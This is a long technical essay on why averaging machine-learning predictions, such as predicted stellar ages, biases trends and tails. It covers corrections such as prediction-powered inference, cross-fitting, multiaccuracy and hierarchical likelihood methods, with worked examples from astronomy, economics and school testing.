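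A neural network can fit a curve, and the exact conditional mean E[y | x] for these stars is a curve. In the middle of the range, slightly younger and slightly older stars are equally common, so the curve follows the readings almost one for one. Near the ends it bends towards the centre. At r = 3.5 its average error is 0.22, compared with 0.31 for the straight line, and at r = 0.5 it is 0.64, compared with 0.58. The better predictor therefore has a slightly larger error at the edge. It also reproduces the pattern in Hogg and Villar's plot, where the predictions depart from the truth mainly at the edges.

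In Bayesian terms, the training population acts as a prior, which is what one believes about a star's age before seeing its light. Hogg (2023), in the abstract of the seminar talk *Is good machine learning bad for science?*, attributes the bias in later analyses to a prior that users usually can't remove or account for. Even a correct prior can cause this bias. Hogg and Villar say the most interesting aspect of their example is that it involves no wrong bias, since the training stars fairly represent the test stars. Each prediction combines one star's light with the same correct prior, so averaging thousands of predictions counts that prior thousands of times. Hogg and Villar prefer to combine likelihoods, which don't include the prior.

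### Which estimates go wrong

The table compares true and predicted ages for the simplified stars, using the straight-line predictor and an unlimited number of stars.

| Quantity | True ages | Predicted ages |
|---|---|---|
| Mean age of all stars | 7 | 7 |
| Change in mean age per unit of radius | −1 | −0.91 |
| Gap in mean age between r = 0.5 and r = 13.5 | 13 | 11.8 |
| Standard deviation of age, all stars | 4.51 | 4.30 |
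| Standard deviation of age at a single radius | 2.00 | 2.23 |
| Share of stars older than 12 | 15.5% | 13.6% |

The overall mean is correct because the errors at small and large radii cancel. Trends and differences between groups come out 9% too small. The spread is too narrow for the whole population but too wide at a single radius, where noise in the readings adds more variation than shrinkage removes. An astronomer who knew only that predictions shrink would expect the spread at a single radius to be too narrow as well.

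Counts in the tails are also too low. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) attributes the underprediction of extreme values to noise in the features, rather than to too few extreme examples or noisy labels, as people often suspect. The simplified stars support this explanation. Their labels are exact and the predictor comes from the full distribution, yet the number of stars with predicted ages above 12 is about 12% lower than the number actually older than 12.

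These errors arise when the prediction replaces the outcome. Predictions are safer as an explanatory variable, since Berkson error there leaves the slope of a simple regression unchanged. But the slopes can be biased once the regression includes a second variable. In *Berkson Error* (2026), the psychologist Ruben Arslan simulated an outcome that depends on two correlated traits, with true coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4. Predicting each trait from its own noisy proxy gave average coefficients of 0.67 and 0.53, while predicting both traits from both proxies gave 0.60 and 0.40. In the second version, each prediction already contained everything the other proxy could add about that trait, which is the same condition that makes E[ŷ | r] correct.

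### The same result in economics and school testing

Economists ran into this problem when they needed two variables that no single survey records. US surveys that measure household spending in detail collect little data on income and wealth, and vice versa. A common solution is to learn the relation between food spending and total spending in one survey, predict total spending in the other, and regress the predictions on wealth. *Regression with an Imputed Dependent Variable* (Crossley, Levell and Poupakis, 2019) assumes that both surveys are random samples of the same population, which rules out shift, and proves that the estimated effect of wealth converges to the true effect multiplied by R², the share of the variance in total spending that food spending captures. That share is typically between 50% and 70%, so the estimated effect is 30% to 50% too small.

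Crossley and colleagues also examined a common fix, which adds a randomly chosen error to each prediction so that the predictions vary as much as real spending does. This corrects the variance but not the slope, because the added errors are unrelated to wealth.

Lee and Chen derive the same factor for any least-squares prediction that an analyst regresses on an outside variable, and give studies of brain age as an example. For the simplified stars, R² and λ both equal 0.91.

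Policy trials often have this structure. To measure a programme's effect on crop burning or deforestation, researchers train a model to recognise the outcome in satellite images, apply it to the trial areas, and compare the mean predictions for treated and untreated places. *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes* (Rambachan, Singh and Viviano, 2024) found this method in half of the papers that used remotely sensed outcomes in leading general-interest economics journals from 2015 to 2024. It proves that, for a yes-or-no outcome and no other covariates, the method estimates κτ, where τ is the true effect and κ is at least 0 but less than 1 whenever the images predict the outcome imperfectly. If the images carry no information about the outcome, every place gets the same prediction and the estimated effect is zero, whatever the programme did. The shrinkage remains even if places are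 randomly assigned to the training data or the trial.

In a study of payments to Indian farmers to stop burning crops, Rambachan and colleagues estimate that the usual method understates the programme's effect by 47%. Shift may explain part of this understatement, because the ground checks in the training data came from a different time of the season. The proof for random allocation is better evidence of bias without shift, though it doesn't show how large the bias typically is.

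An older simulation comes from school testing. Large surveys ask each pupil only a few questions, so individual scores are noisy. In *What are plausible values and why are they useful?*, von Davier, Gonzalez and Mislevy simulated 4,000 pupils whose true abilities were known, on a scale where ability has a standard deviation of about 1. Average ability differed between pupils from richer and poorer homes, but not between pupils from two types of school. One scoring method estimated each pupil's ability as the average ability consistent with their answers, given the distribution of ability among all pupils. This estimate is closely related to E[y | x].

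With eight questions per pupil, the estimated overall mean was accurate, at 0.00 against a true value of −0.01. The richer and poorer groups averaged 0.56 and −0.55, compared with true averages of 0.69 and −0.71, so the estimated gap was 79% of the true one. The formula of Crossley and colleagues would have predicted about this much shrinkage, since the standard deviation was 0.87 for the scores and 0.99 for the true abilities, and the square of that ratio is 0.77. The tails also moved inwards, with the 90th percentile at 1.22 instead of 1.31. The comparison of school types was barely affected because the true difference was close to zero. When the scoring method took each pupil's home background into account, the group averages were 0.69 and −0.68.

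The bias is sometimes small. *Potential Bias in Analysis Results Using Variables Not Included in the Model*, a page from the US government's education statistics agency (NCES), describes the same effect in the national school assessment, where analysts estimate abilities from test answers and many facts about each pupil. Results for a variable outside that set are usually too small. In data from 1988, the bias was under 5% in simple regressions and under 10% in multiple regressions, because the variables in the model already contained much of the information in the missing ones. That overlap reduces bias in simple comparisons, but according to NCES it increases bias when a regression includes both variables from the model and variables left out of it.

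The proofs that an effect shrinks by a known factor also assume that r is related to the features only through the label. Lee and Chen assume this for the outside variable, Crossley and colleagues for wealth, and Rambachan and colleagues for the treatment. When the assumption fails, predictions can overstate the effect instead. Suppose part of the noise in the stellar readings comes from interstellar dust, which is unrelated to age and raises readings by 1 in half of the sky and lowers them by 1 in the other half. The predictions then average 7.91 in one half and 6.09 in the other. Comparing the two halves would show an age difference of 1.8 where none exists, even though the training and test data share one distribution. So an analyst can't assume that a difference found in predictions is a lower limit on the true difference.

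### Checking the errors against the grouping variable

The validation plot in Hogg and Villar's simulation could not have revealed the problem. For a calibrated predictor, the covariance of y and ŷ equals the variance of ŷ, so a regression of true values on predictions has a slope of exactly one, however weak the features are. Arslan's essay began with a colleague's question about such a slope, which seemed too good for predictions that contained errors. Regressing predictions on true values instead gives a slope of λ, which reveals the shrinkage. Neither plot includes r, so neither can show how wrong a trend with r will be.

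A plot that can do so takes the labelled objects that played no part in training, computes the error y − ŷ for each, and averages the errors within bins of r. If the averages are near zero throughout, the predictions are giving the right mean at every r. For the simplified stars they run from +0.58 at r = 0.5 to −0.58 at r = 13.5. For a linear trend the check is exact, whatever the model:

slope of y on r − slope of ŷ on r = slope of (y − ŷ) on r.

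von Davier and colleagues' simulated pupils show what the check can find. Among pupils with four of the eight questions right, those from richer homes had an average true ability of 0.21 and those from poorer homes −0.30. There was a gap in the same direction, between 0.42 and 0.73, at every score from zero to eight. Between the two types of school, pupils with equal scores never differed by more than 0.08 on average. The same scores therefore passed the check for one grouping and failed it for another, and an analyst has to repeat it for every variable that enters the later analysis.

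Hogg and Villar doubt that such checks can fix a catalogue, because there are usually too few validation objects to measure the bias accurately. This is too pessimistic for an example like theirs. With 2,048 labelled stars in 14 bins, the average error in a bin has a standard error of about 0.11, or 0.14 if the labels are as noisy as theirs. A bias of 0.58 would stand out in either case. A straight line fitted to all 2,048 errors shows the bias even more clearly, with a slope of −0.090 and a standard error of 0.007. The check needs no new data, since the radius of every validation star is known. The same errors can also be used to correct the estimate.

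Their doubt is more reasonable for small groups or unforeseen analyses. Users of a public catalogue may sort its stars by variables that its makers never considered, and they may not have the held-out labels. Even users who have the labels can be misled if the labels contain errors that vary with r, because the check then compares the predictions with a faulty standard.

### Is every subgroup a distribution shift?

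One could object that these examples do involve a shift. Stars at r = 0.5 have a mean age of 13.5, whereas the training stars had a mean of 7. Averaging the predictions at that radius therefore applies the model to a population with different label frequencies, which is label shift. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025), for example, uses the term "distribution shift" in this way when it describes a study that targets a specific subpopulation with a model trained on a more general one.

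The algebra partly supports the objection. Rambachan and colleagues write the bias in a treated group in terms of how common each outcome is there and how common it is in the training data. Correcting for label shift also works in theory. If we replace the training population's ages with those found at r = 0.5, which have mean 13.5 and variance 4, Bayes' rule changes the prediction to two-thirds of the reading plus one-third of 13.5. The average prediction at that radius is then 13.5, the correct value. This corrected prediction is E[y | x, r], so adjusting for a shift at each radius is equivalent to adding radius to the features. Whether to call the difference between a subgroup and the whole population a "shift" is then a matter of terminology.

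Whichever word one uses, an analyst who made the usual comparison of the training and test sets would find no shift, as with the star cluster in the two-age example. The weights that correct a mismatch between the sets would therefore all equal 1. An analyst who averaged the predictions because the data sets showed no shift would get the wrong trend.

A difference in label frequencies between groups also isn't enough to cause the bias. Red and blue stars can differ greatly in age, and their average predicted ages can still be correct when colour is a feature. The bias depends on whether group membership helps predict the label once the features are known, and label frequencies alone aren't enough to determine this.

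Some of the errors are in statistics for the whole population rather than a subgroup. The standard deviation of the predicted ages is 4.30 instead of 4.51, and the share of stars predicted to be older than 12 is 13.6% instead of 15.5%. The training data came from this same population, so distribution shift cannot explain these errors.

Accepting the objection also greatly limits what a held-out test can show. If every radius counts as a separate population, a good score on a random held-out sample doesn't show that the predictions are accurate at any particular radius. It still shows that the average loss over all stars is low, but confirming a trend with radius would require labelled stars at each radius, which the check of errors against r already requires.

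## The case that a labelled sample can correct the estimate

Astronomers can use labelled stars at each radius to correct a trend as well as to detect that it is wrong. If the predictions in a bin are 0.58 too low on average, they can add 0.58 to the mean prediction. Hogg and Villar doubt that such corrections work in general, since labels are usually scarce. Many statisticians disagree, arguing that a modest number of trusted labels can remove the bias from an estimate built on any model, and that having few labels makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it.

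### Modelling the errors

Wang, McCormick and Leek (2020) proposed an early correction in *Methods for correcting inference based on outcomes predicted by machine learning*. They called the problem post-prediction inference and assumed that one process generates all the data. The analyst trains a model on one labelled set, then uses a separate labelled set to fit a simple "relationship model" of how true labels depend on predictions. The analyst then uses the relationship model to simulate labels for the unlabelled data, runs the intended regression on them, and repeats this many times to get an estimate and its standard error.

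In a simulated example, a regression on the true outcomes gave a coefficient of 3.87 with a standard error of 0.14. The same regression on a random forest's predictions gave 3.7 with a standard error of 0.068, so the uncorrected estimate was slightly low and its standard error was about half what it should have been.

The method requires every variable in the later regression to be among the model's features, and guiding radius is not. The Gaussian example, in which each star's reading is its age plus noise, shows that the trend can stay biased when this requirement isn't met. The best prediction in that example is calibrated, so stars predicted at 12 have true ages averaging 12, and the relationship model simulates ages with the same average. This restores the missing scatter but leaves the trend with radius at −0.91 instead of −1. Crossley and colleagues similarly found that the slope was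 still wrong after they added random errors to predicted household spending. *Do We Really Even Need Data?*, a review of the field by Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues (2025), reports that later critics found the method assumes the predictions already reflect the true relation between the outcome and the variables of interest.

### Adding back the average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, did without a relationship model and measured the average error directly. Their method, PPI for short, needs a large unlabelled set and a correction sample, which consists of objects that have both a trusted label and a prediction and that played no part in training. To estimate a mean, the analyst averages the predictions for the N unlabelled objects and adds the average error for the n objects in the correction sample:

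θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)),

where f is the model, x̃ⱼ are the features of an unlabelled object, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the features and label of an object in the correction sample.

The proof that this estimate is unbiased is short. Suppose that both sets of objects come from the same distribution and that f does not depend on either set. The expected value of θ̂ is then

E[f(x)] + E[y] − E[f(x)] = E[y].

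The terms in f cancel whatever f is, so the estimate is unbiased even if the model is very inaccurate or its training data come from a different population. Even a correction sample of one object would give an unbiased estimate, though a very imprecise one.

For the mean of a group, both sums include only members of that group. In the two-age example, the predictions for the old cluster average 8.08. The prediction errors for its labelled members average 1.92, and adding the two gives the correct age of 10.

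The variance of the estimate is Var(ŷ)/N + Var(y − ŷ)/n, where N is the number of unlabelled examples and n is the number of labelled ones. When the unlabelled set is large, nearly all the variance comes from the second term, so more accurate predictions give a narrower confidence interval.

Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients by choosing a suitable measure of error for each. For the trend in the Gaussian example, the analyst adds the slope of the errors, −0.09, to the slope of the predictions, −0.91. For the share of stars older than 12, the analyst adds the difference between the true and predicted shares in the correction sample, which averages 1.9 percentage points, to the predicted 13.6%.

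The formula for the mean predates machine learning. Survey statisticians call it the difference estimator, and Salerno and colleagues quote a 1943 description of estimating a hard-to-measure quantity from a correlated one that is easier to obtain. The main novelty is that the easier quantity now often comes from a model whose workings and training data the analyst can't inspect.

Systematic errors in the labels, such as missed diagnoses in medical records, carry over to the corrected estimate. Random measurement noise does not bias a mean, but it can bias other quantities. If the ages in the correction sample have noise of variance 1, the corrected standard deviation of age is 4.62 instead of the true 4.51.

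### Choosing a weight for the predictions

A bad model can't bias PPI, but it can make the estimate less precise than one from the labels alone. In the old cluster, every labelled star has an age of exactly 10, so the average label has no sampling error. PPI with 20 labelled members has a standard error of about 0.32, because the model predicts 8.8 for some members and 5.2 for others. Lee and Kim (2026), in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*, found a smaller loss of precision when they used a crude step function as the model. With 200 labels in a population of 2,000, the PPI intervals were 6% wider than those from labels alone, but still contained the true mean about 95% of the time.

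The tuned version, PPI++, gives the predictions an adjustable weight w. It starts from the average label in the correction sample and adds

w × (average prediction, unlabelled objects − average prediction, correction sample).

Setting w = 0 gives the labels-only estimate, and w = 1 gives ordinary PPI. The difference in brackets has an expected value of zero, so any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the weight that minimises the variance:

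w* = Cov(y, ŷ) / [(1 + n/N) Var(ŷ)].

The resulting variance is

(Var(y)/n) × [1 − R² × N/(n + N)],

where R² is the squared correlation between labels and predictions. The labels alone have variance Var(y)/n, and the factor in square brackets is never greater than 1, so the predictions can't make the estimate less precise. In the old cluster, the covariance is zero because the labels don't vary. The weight is then zero, and PPI++ returns the exact answer.

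This guarantee holds only in large samples, because the analyst has to estimate the weight from the same labels. If labels and predictions are jointly Gaussian and the unlabelled set is very large, estimating the weight multiplies the variance by (n − 2)/(n − 3). PPI++ then improves on the labels alone only if R² exceeds 1/(n − 2), or 10% for a correction sample of 12. Wang, Wen and Zou (2025), in *Empirical Likelihood Meets Prediction-Powered Inference*, obtain a similar large-sample guarantee without choosing a weight for the predictions. They reweight the labelled objects so that, for example, the weighted average of these objects' predictions matches the average prediction for all objects.

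Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, note that the gains from PPI++ are often small or negligible, and they construct a case with no gain. The label is a feature x plus noise, where x is centred on 1, and the model predicts (x − 1)² − 1. The predictions fall as x increases towards 1 and rise as x increases beyond it, so their overall correlation with the labels is zero. Using only the predictions for objects with x above 1, in both samples, keeps the estimate unbiased and lowers its variance by up to 16%. A single weight for all predictions can therefore waste information when the predictions relate to the labels differently in different parts of the data.

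### Why training labels need cross-fitting

The proof for PPI requires a model that does not depend on the correction sample. If the analyst reuses the training labels as the correction sample, the model's errors will look too small. If the model had memorised those labels, the correction would be zero, and the corrected estimate would be the raw average of the predictions.

Setting some labels aside avoids this, but those labels can't then help train the model. Cross-fitting lets every label serve both purposes:

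1. Split the labelled objects at random into, say, five equal parts.
2. Train a model on four of the parts and record its errors on the fifth. Do this five times, leaving out a different part each time.
3. For each unlabelled object, average the predictions of the five models.
4. Add the average of all the recorded errors to the average prediction.

Each model is checked only against labels it did not learn from. The earlier proof applies to each of the five models separately, so the combined estimate is also unbiased. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, the 2023 paper that introduced this method, reports simulations in which it gave narrower and more stable intervals than ordinary PPI.

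In simulations with 10,000 repetitions, Lee and Kim measured the effect of using the same labels to train a model and to correct its estimate. The label was a wavy function of one feature plus noise, and a flexible regression learned the curve from 200 labelled objects in a population of 2,000. When they reused those 200 labels for the correction, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true mean 87.1% of the time, compared with 94.0% with cross-fitting. Neither version was noticeably biased, but reusing the labels made the intervals about a quarter too short. With 50 labels in a population of 500, the intervals contained the true mean 57.9% of the time without cross-fitting and 91.7% with it.

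Lee and Kim also tested a formula that widens the interval after a single round of training. It worked about as well, but analysts would need to derive a new formula for each kind of model.

Cross-fitting can't make up for having too few labels to train a useful model. On Lee and Kim's second curve, which has several narrow bumps, the typical error (root mean squared) with 50 labels was 0.51 for cross-fitted PPI and 0.23 for the plain average of the labels. This contradicts their conclusion that cross-fitting consistently outperformed the labels alone. Their version gave the predictions full weight, so PPI++ might have done better. An accurate model trained on other data would avoid this problem.

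### The fourteen bins again

In the Gaussian example, the analyst wants the mean age in each of 14 bins of guiding radius. Suppose the labels have measurement noise of variance 1, as in Hogg and Villar's simulation, and the analyst has all 6,144 of their labelled stars (4,096 for training and 2,048 for validation). Each bin then has about 439 labelled stars and 7,143 unlabelled ones. For the innermost bin, the straight-line predictor gives these results:

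| Estimate of mean age | Labels used for the average or correction, all bins | Bias | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw predictions | 0 | −0.58 | 0.027 |
| Training labels alone | 4,096 | 0 | 0.132 |
| All labels alone | 6,144 | 0 | 0.108 |
| PPI with validation stars only | 2,048 | 0 | 0.138 |
| Cross-fitted PPI | 6,144 | 0 | 0.083 |
| Cross-fitted PPI++ | 6,144 | 0 | 0.075 |

These figures leave out the uncertainty in the fitted line, which is negligible with thousands of labels and only two coefficients to estimate.

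PPI removes the bias here, but using only the validation stars for the correction is slightly less precise than following Hogg and Villar's advice to use the training set alone. Cross-fitting uses all 6,144 labels in the correction, which reduces the standard error from 0.108 to 0.083. Choosing the best weight, about 0.69, reduces it to 0.075. For the overall trend, the slope has a standard error of 0.007 with the labels alone and 0.005 with cross-fitted PPI, while the slope from the raw predictions is off by 0.09.

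In the bins near r = 7, where the raw predictions have almost no bias, they are still usually closer to the truth than the corrected estimates. But an analyst who doesn't know the true trend can't be sure which bins have so little bias without measuring the errors.

Salerno and colleagues tried the correction on real records. Florida's voter files include each voter's self-reported race, so they could compare true turnout in the 2008 election with turnout estimated from race predicted by surname. They then assumed that race was known for only 20% of voters and applied PPI.

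| Group | True turnout | Using predicted race | After PPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 74.88% | 73.92% | 74.86% |
| Black | 71.55% | 71.45% | 71.37% |
| Hispanic | 62.82% | 63.36% | 62.87% |
| Asian | 61.00% | 60.69% | 60.87% |
| Other | 63.84% | 62.13% | 63.27% |

The correction reduced the error for four of the five groups. For Black voters the error grew from 0.10 to 0.18 percentage points, which is possible because there was little bias to remove and the correction has its own sampling error. The comparison shows that PPI can reduce bias in real data, but not how much the predictions contributed, because it doesn't include turnout estimated from the labelled 20% alone.

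### How many labels the predictions save

When the unlabelled set is very large, the variance formula for PPI++ reduces to (1 − R²) × Var(y)/n. Chen and colleagues use this to estimate how many labels a study needs. Predictions reduce the number needed for a given precision by a fraction of roughly R², so an R² of 0.5 halves the number and an R² of 0.9 cuts it by up to 90%. They show that, for a calibrated model, no method that uses the predictions to estimate a population mean without bias can do better in large samples.

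When comparing groups, the relevant R² is the one within each group, which can be much lower than the overall R². In the Gaussian example with noisy labels, R² is 0.87 across all stars but only 0.54 within a bin. Much of the age information in the readings is about the difference between inner and outer stars, which doesn't help to estimate the mean within one bin. Allowing for the finite number of unlabelled stars, using predictions reduces the number of labels needed for the same precision by 51%. The 6,144 labels with predictions are therefore as informative as about 12,500 labels without them, and the 100,000 unlabelled stars add as much information as about 6,300 extra labelled ones.

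The correction tends to save the fewest labels when the raw predictions are most biased. With an R² of 0.36, for example, raw predictions can make an effect look 64% smaller than it is. At that R², PPI++ saves at most about 36% of the labels if R² is no higher within groups than overall. When features are as weak as those in Hogg and Villar's simulation, using the labels alone may work almost as well as correcting the predictions.

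### Giving the model the grouping variable

If the publisher of a catalogue knows that users will study age against radius, it can include radius as a feature in the model, which removes the bias from the ideal prediction. In the Gaussian example, this also reduces the average squared error against individual stars' true ages from 1.82 to 1.33.

Salerno and colleagues show how much an estimate can depend on which features the model is trained on. They simulated an outcome equal to the sum of ten independent features plus noise, so its true slope on the first feature is 1. A random forest trained on the other nine features gave a slope near zero, even though those nine account for 82% of the variance in the outcome. A forest trained on all ten gave a slope close to 1.

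Adding the feature doesn't guarantee an unbiased result in practice, because random forests and other flexible models often shrink a feature's effect when training data are limited. The usual standard errors are also too small, because they are calculated as if predictions were measurements. In the Gaussian example, an analyst who averaged the new predictions in one bin would get a standard error of about 0.02, which leaves out the uncertainty in the age–radius relation the model learned from its labels.

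Predictions that already include a trend are also poor evidence for that trend elsewhere. In the Gaussian example, one-third of each new prediction comes from the mean age at the star's radius, so two stars with a reading of 10 get predicted ages of 10.3 at r = 3 and 9.0 at r = 7. If an astronomer applied the model to a region of the Galaxy where mean age doesn't change with radius, the predictions would still show a slope of −0.33. Distribution shift causes this error, and the added feature makes the model more vulnerable to it.

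The publisher must therefore know the grouping variable before training, record it for every labelled object, and tell users that the model used it. Users who group by a different variable may still get biased results. For example, a catalogue built with radius as a feature could give the wrong trend of age with chemical composition if composition contains information about age that the spectrum and radius don't.

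### Requiring zero average error in many groups

Computer scientists have proposed a broader requirement called multiaccuracy. The publisher names a collection of groups, which can overlap, and adjusts the model until the average error in each is close to zero. Formally, for every group G in the collection,

|E[(y − ŷ) × 1(object is in G)]| ≤ α,

where the indicator is 1 for members of G and 0 for everyone else, and α is a small tolerance.

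One way to do this is to find a group that fails the test, add its average error to the predictions of all its members, and repeat. If the group makes up a share s of the population and has an average error e, the adjustment lowers the average squared error by s × e², which is at least α² for any group that fails the test. Since the average squared error can't fall below zero, the process must end.

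Ordinary training can easily leave such errors in place because they hardly affect the average squared error. In the Gaussian example, removing the error of 0.58 in the innermost bin lowers the overall average squared error by 0.024, from 1.82. Removing the average error in every bin lowers it only to 1.69.

If the groups don't overlap, as with the 14 radius bins, adding each group's average error gives the same group means as PPI. Unlike with PPI, the publisher makes this correction once for everyone and must choose the groups in advance. The model also needs each new object's group membership as an input, so the correction is a limited way of adding the grouping variable as a feature.

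Multiaccuracy becomes difficult when the publisher wants to cover many possible uses. Suppose a catalogue records ten variables, each divided into 14 bins, and the publisher wants correct means for every combination of bins from any two variables. That makes 8,820 groups. If the 6,144 labelled stars are spread evenly, each group has about 31, and its average error has a standard error of about 0.29. Even if no group were really biased, about six would show an average error greater than 1 by chance. Adjusting for these would add errors to the catalogue. Users also have no guarantee for groups that aren't on the list and can't be assembled from groups that are.

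PPI is easier to use when nobody knows in advance what questions users will ask. The publisher can release the labelled objects with their identities and their cross-fitted predictions, each made by a model that didn't learn from that object's label. A user with a new grouping variable can look up or measure it for those objects and calculate the correction. This is practical for a star catalogue but harder for medical records or commercial models. Salerno and colleagues note that privacy and proprietary restrictions often keep training data from researchers, who may then have to collect their own correction sample.

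### How far this answers Hogg and Villar

Hogg and Villar's claim that the bias can't in general be removed is too strong. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) removes it for any model if the correction sample is drawn at random from the population in question. A smaller correction sample gives a wider confidence interval, so a user can see from the interval whether there were enough labels.

They are more convincing on how little the unlabelled stars can add. In the Gaussian example, cross-fitted PPI would have a standard error of about 0.078 in each bin even with a billion unlabelled stars, only slightly less than the 0.083 with 100,000. The precision of an unbiased estimate still depends mostly on the number of labels. Users also cannot make the correction from a catalogue that contains only predictions.

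Small groups remain difficult to correct. A group with 0.1% of the stars would have about six of the 6,144 labels. If its raw predictions had a bias of 0.58, the corrected mean would have a standard error of about 0.66, so correcting would make the typical error slightly larger. The correction would begin to help at eight labelled stars. In *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference*, Sui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) address a related problem, estimating the average label at one exact value of the features. They weight labelled objects by their relevance to that value, apply a PPI correction to the weighted averages, and obtain much narrower intervals than with labels alone. But using neighbouring objects assumes that the average label changes smoothly with the features, and brings back some bias if it doesn't.

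Labels that aren't a random sample are a more serious problem. Hogg and Villar note that labelled data are usually "the best data, or the earliest, or the easiest to obtain". Suppose half the stars in a catalogue are bright and half are faint, and the predicted ages are right on average for bright stars but 1 billion years too low for faint ones. The average age should be adjusted upwards by 0.5 billion years. If 90% of the labelled stars are bright, PPI adds only 0.1 billion years. Collecting more labels in the same way would reduce the estimate's uncertainty but leave this bias in place.

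Weighting can fix this if the analyst knows how likely each star was to get a label. Dividing each error by that probability gives the labelled faint stars the right weight in the correction. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) gives two conditions for this to work. The chance of getting a label may depend on an object's observed features, but among objects with the same features it must not depend on what the label would be. Every kind of object must also have some chance of being labelled. If the probabilities are unknown, the analyst can estimate them, and some methods remain valid if either the model of labelling or the model of the outcome is correct.

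*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) finds that existing PPI methods lack a general, theoretically justified way to handle labelled and unlabelled sets with different feature distributions, and proposes estimators that provide one. Past decisions can also determine which cases have labels. For example, a bank sees repayment only for the loans it approved. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) notes that PPI doesn't address this problem, and instead combines a model of the outcome with weights based on each case's chance of being labelled.

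Weighting can't make up for having no labels from an entire part of the population. *Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) illustrates this with a classifier of clothing images that has to work on both upright images and images rotated by 20 degrees. Given the assumed limit on how much the two kinds of image could differ, labelling some of each was enough to measure the classifier's error to the required accuracy, but no number of labelled upright images alone was enough. Similarly, if none of the faint stars in a catalogue has a measured age, measuring the ages of more bright stars can't show how wrong the predictions for faint stars are.

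## The case for publishing likelihoods or modelling populations directly

PPI needs trusted labels from every part of the population, and astronomers often don't have them. Some researchers instead propose changing what catalogue makers release. They argue that a single best label per object is unsuitable for anyone who plans to combine objects. The makers should either publish each object's likelihood, which gives the probability of its data given each possible label, or fit the population directly instead of labelling individual objects.

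### How a prior gets counted many times

The best squared-error prediction, E[y | x], is the mean of a posterior distribution, which describes what one should believe about a label after seeing the features. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) × p(y),

where p(x | y) is the likelihood and the prior p(y) is, as before, the distribution of labels in the training population.

Take a cluster of stars that all have a true age of 10. As in the Gaussian example, the training population has a mean age of 7 and a variance of 20.33, and each star's reading is its age plus noise of variance 2. A star with a reading of 10 then has a posterior mean of

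(10/2 + 7/20.33) / (1/2 + 1/20.33) = 9.73

and a standard deviation of 1.35.

Because the stars share one unknown age, an analyst might combine them by multiplying their posteriors. The product of N posteriors contains N likelihoods, as it should, but it also contains the prior to the Nth power. The effect is the same as adding N independent measurements that each put the cluster's age at 7. The correct calculation multiplies the likelihoods and uses the prior once. If the readings average exactly 10, the results are as follows:

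| Stars | Posteriors multiplied | Likelihoods multiplied, prior used once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.73 ± 1.35 | 9.73 ± 1.35 |
| 25 | 9.73 ± 0.27 | 9.99 ± 0.28 |
| 2,500 | 9.73 ± 0.03 | 10.00 ± 0.03 |

Repeating the prior puts the answer one error bar from the truth with 25 stars and ten error bars from it with 2,500. Averaging the stars' predictions also gives 9.73.

In the slides *Is machine learning good or bad for astrophysics?*, Hogg compares averaging the posterior estimates of 1,000 stars to raising the prior to the 1,000th power. Hogg adds in a 2023 blog post, *an insight about machine learning*, that the prior eventually dominates in many cases. It doesn't in this example, because the weight of the data grows as fast as the weight of the prior. The prior keeps 9% of the total weight, and the estimate stays at 9.73. The problem is that the error bar keeps shrinking even though the estimate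 is wrong.

### Models that predict the data from the labels

One way to get a likelihood is to run the regression in the other direction. The Cannon, a widely used method for stellar spectra, does this in three steps:

1. At each wavelength, fit the brightness of the training stars as a function of their labels, and estimate the scatter that the labels leave unexplained.
2. For a new star, choose a candidate set of labels, predict the spectrum, and calculate how probable the observed spectrum would be.
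3. Repeat for other candidates. The results trace out the likelihood, and its peak is the maximum-likelihood estimate.

*Data-Driven Ages from Asteroseismology for FGK Dwarfs* (2026) applies the method with six labels, including age. The labels are inputs in step 1, so the likelihood doesn't depend on how common each age is among the training stars. The labelled stars can therefore have a different mix of ages from the survey stars, as long as stars with the same labels have the same distribution of spectra in both.

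In the Gaussian example, the maximum-likelihood age is the reading itself. For single stars, it is slightly less accurate than the regression's prediction, with an average squared error of 2.00 instead of 1.82. However, its average is correct at every radius.

Hogg's slides state that averaging maximum-likelihood ages gives an unbiased average age. That holds in the Gaussian example but not in general. In the two-age example, where the instrument is right for 80% of stars, the maximum-likelihood age is again the reading, and the readings in the old cluster average 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 rather than 10. Keeping each star's whole likelihood solves the problem. Suppose 20 of 25 cluster stars read 10 and five read 4. If all 25 share one age, these readings are 4¹⁵ (about a billion) times as probable at age 10 as at age 4.

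Reversing the regression also lets noise in the training labels bias the fit, which doesn't happen in an ordinary regression. If the training ages in the Gaussian example have noise of variance 1, a fit of readings on ages has a slope of 0.95 instead of 1. Ages inferred from that fit are too spread out, and the trend with radius becomes −1.05. *Lux* (2025) addresses this by treating labels and spectra as two noisy outputs of the same hidden description of a star. *M Dwarf Singles and Multis Have Dissimilar Metallicities Indicating Different Origins* (2026) gives the equations, in which a star's labels are Az plus noise and its spectrum is Bz plus noise. Here z is a short list of hidden numbers for that star, and the matrices A and B are the same for all stars. Training finds the values that make the observed labels and spectra most probable, given the reported uncertainty of each label.

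### Fitting a population's distribution

Stars outside a single cluster have many different ages, so an analyst can't multiply their likelihoods as if they shared one. Hierarchical inference treats each star's age as a draw from a population distribution f_α(y) and estimates the parameters α of that distribution. The probability of all the data is

L(α) = ∏ₙ ∫ p(xₙ | y) f_α(y) dy,

with one factor for each star n. The analyst looks for the values of α that make L(α) large.

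Hogg, Myers and Bovy (2010), in *Inferring the eccentricity distribution*, show how to do this when a catalogue contains posteriors instead of likelihoods. Suppose that for each star the catalogue gives K random draws from its posterior, yₙ₁ to yₙₖ, computed with a known prior p₀. Then, up to a constant,

L(α) ≈ ∏ₙ (1/K) Σₖ f_α(yₙₖ) / p₀(yₙₖ).

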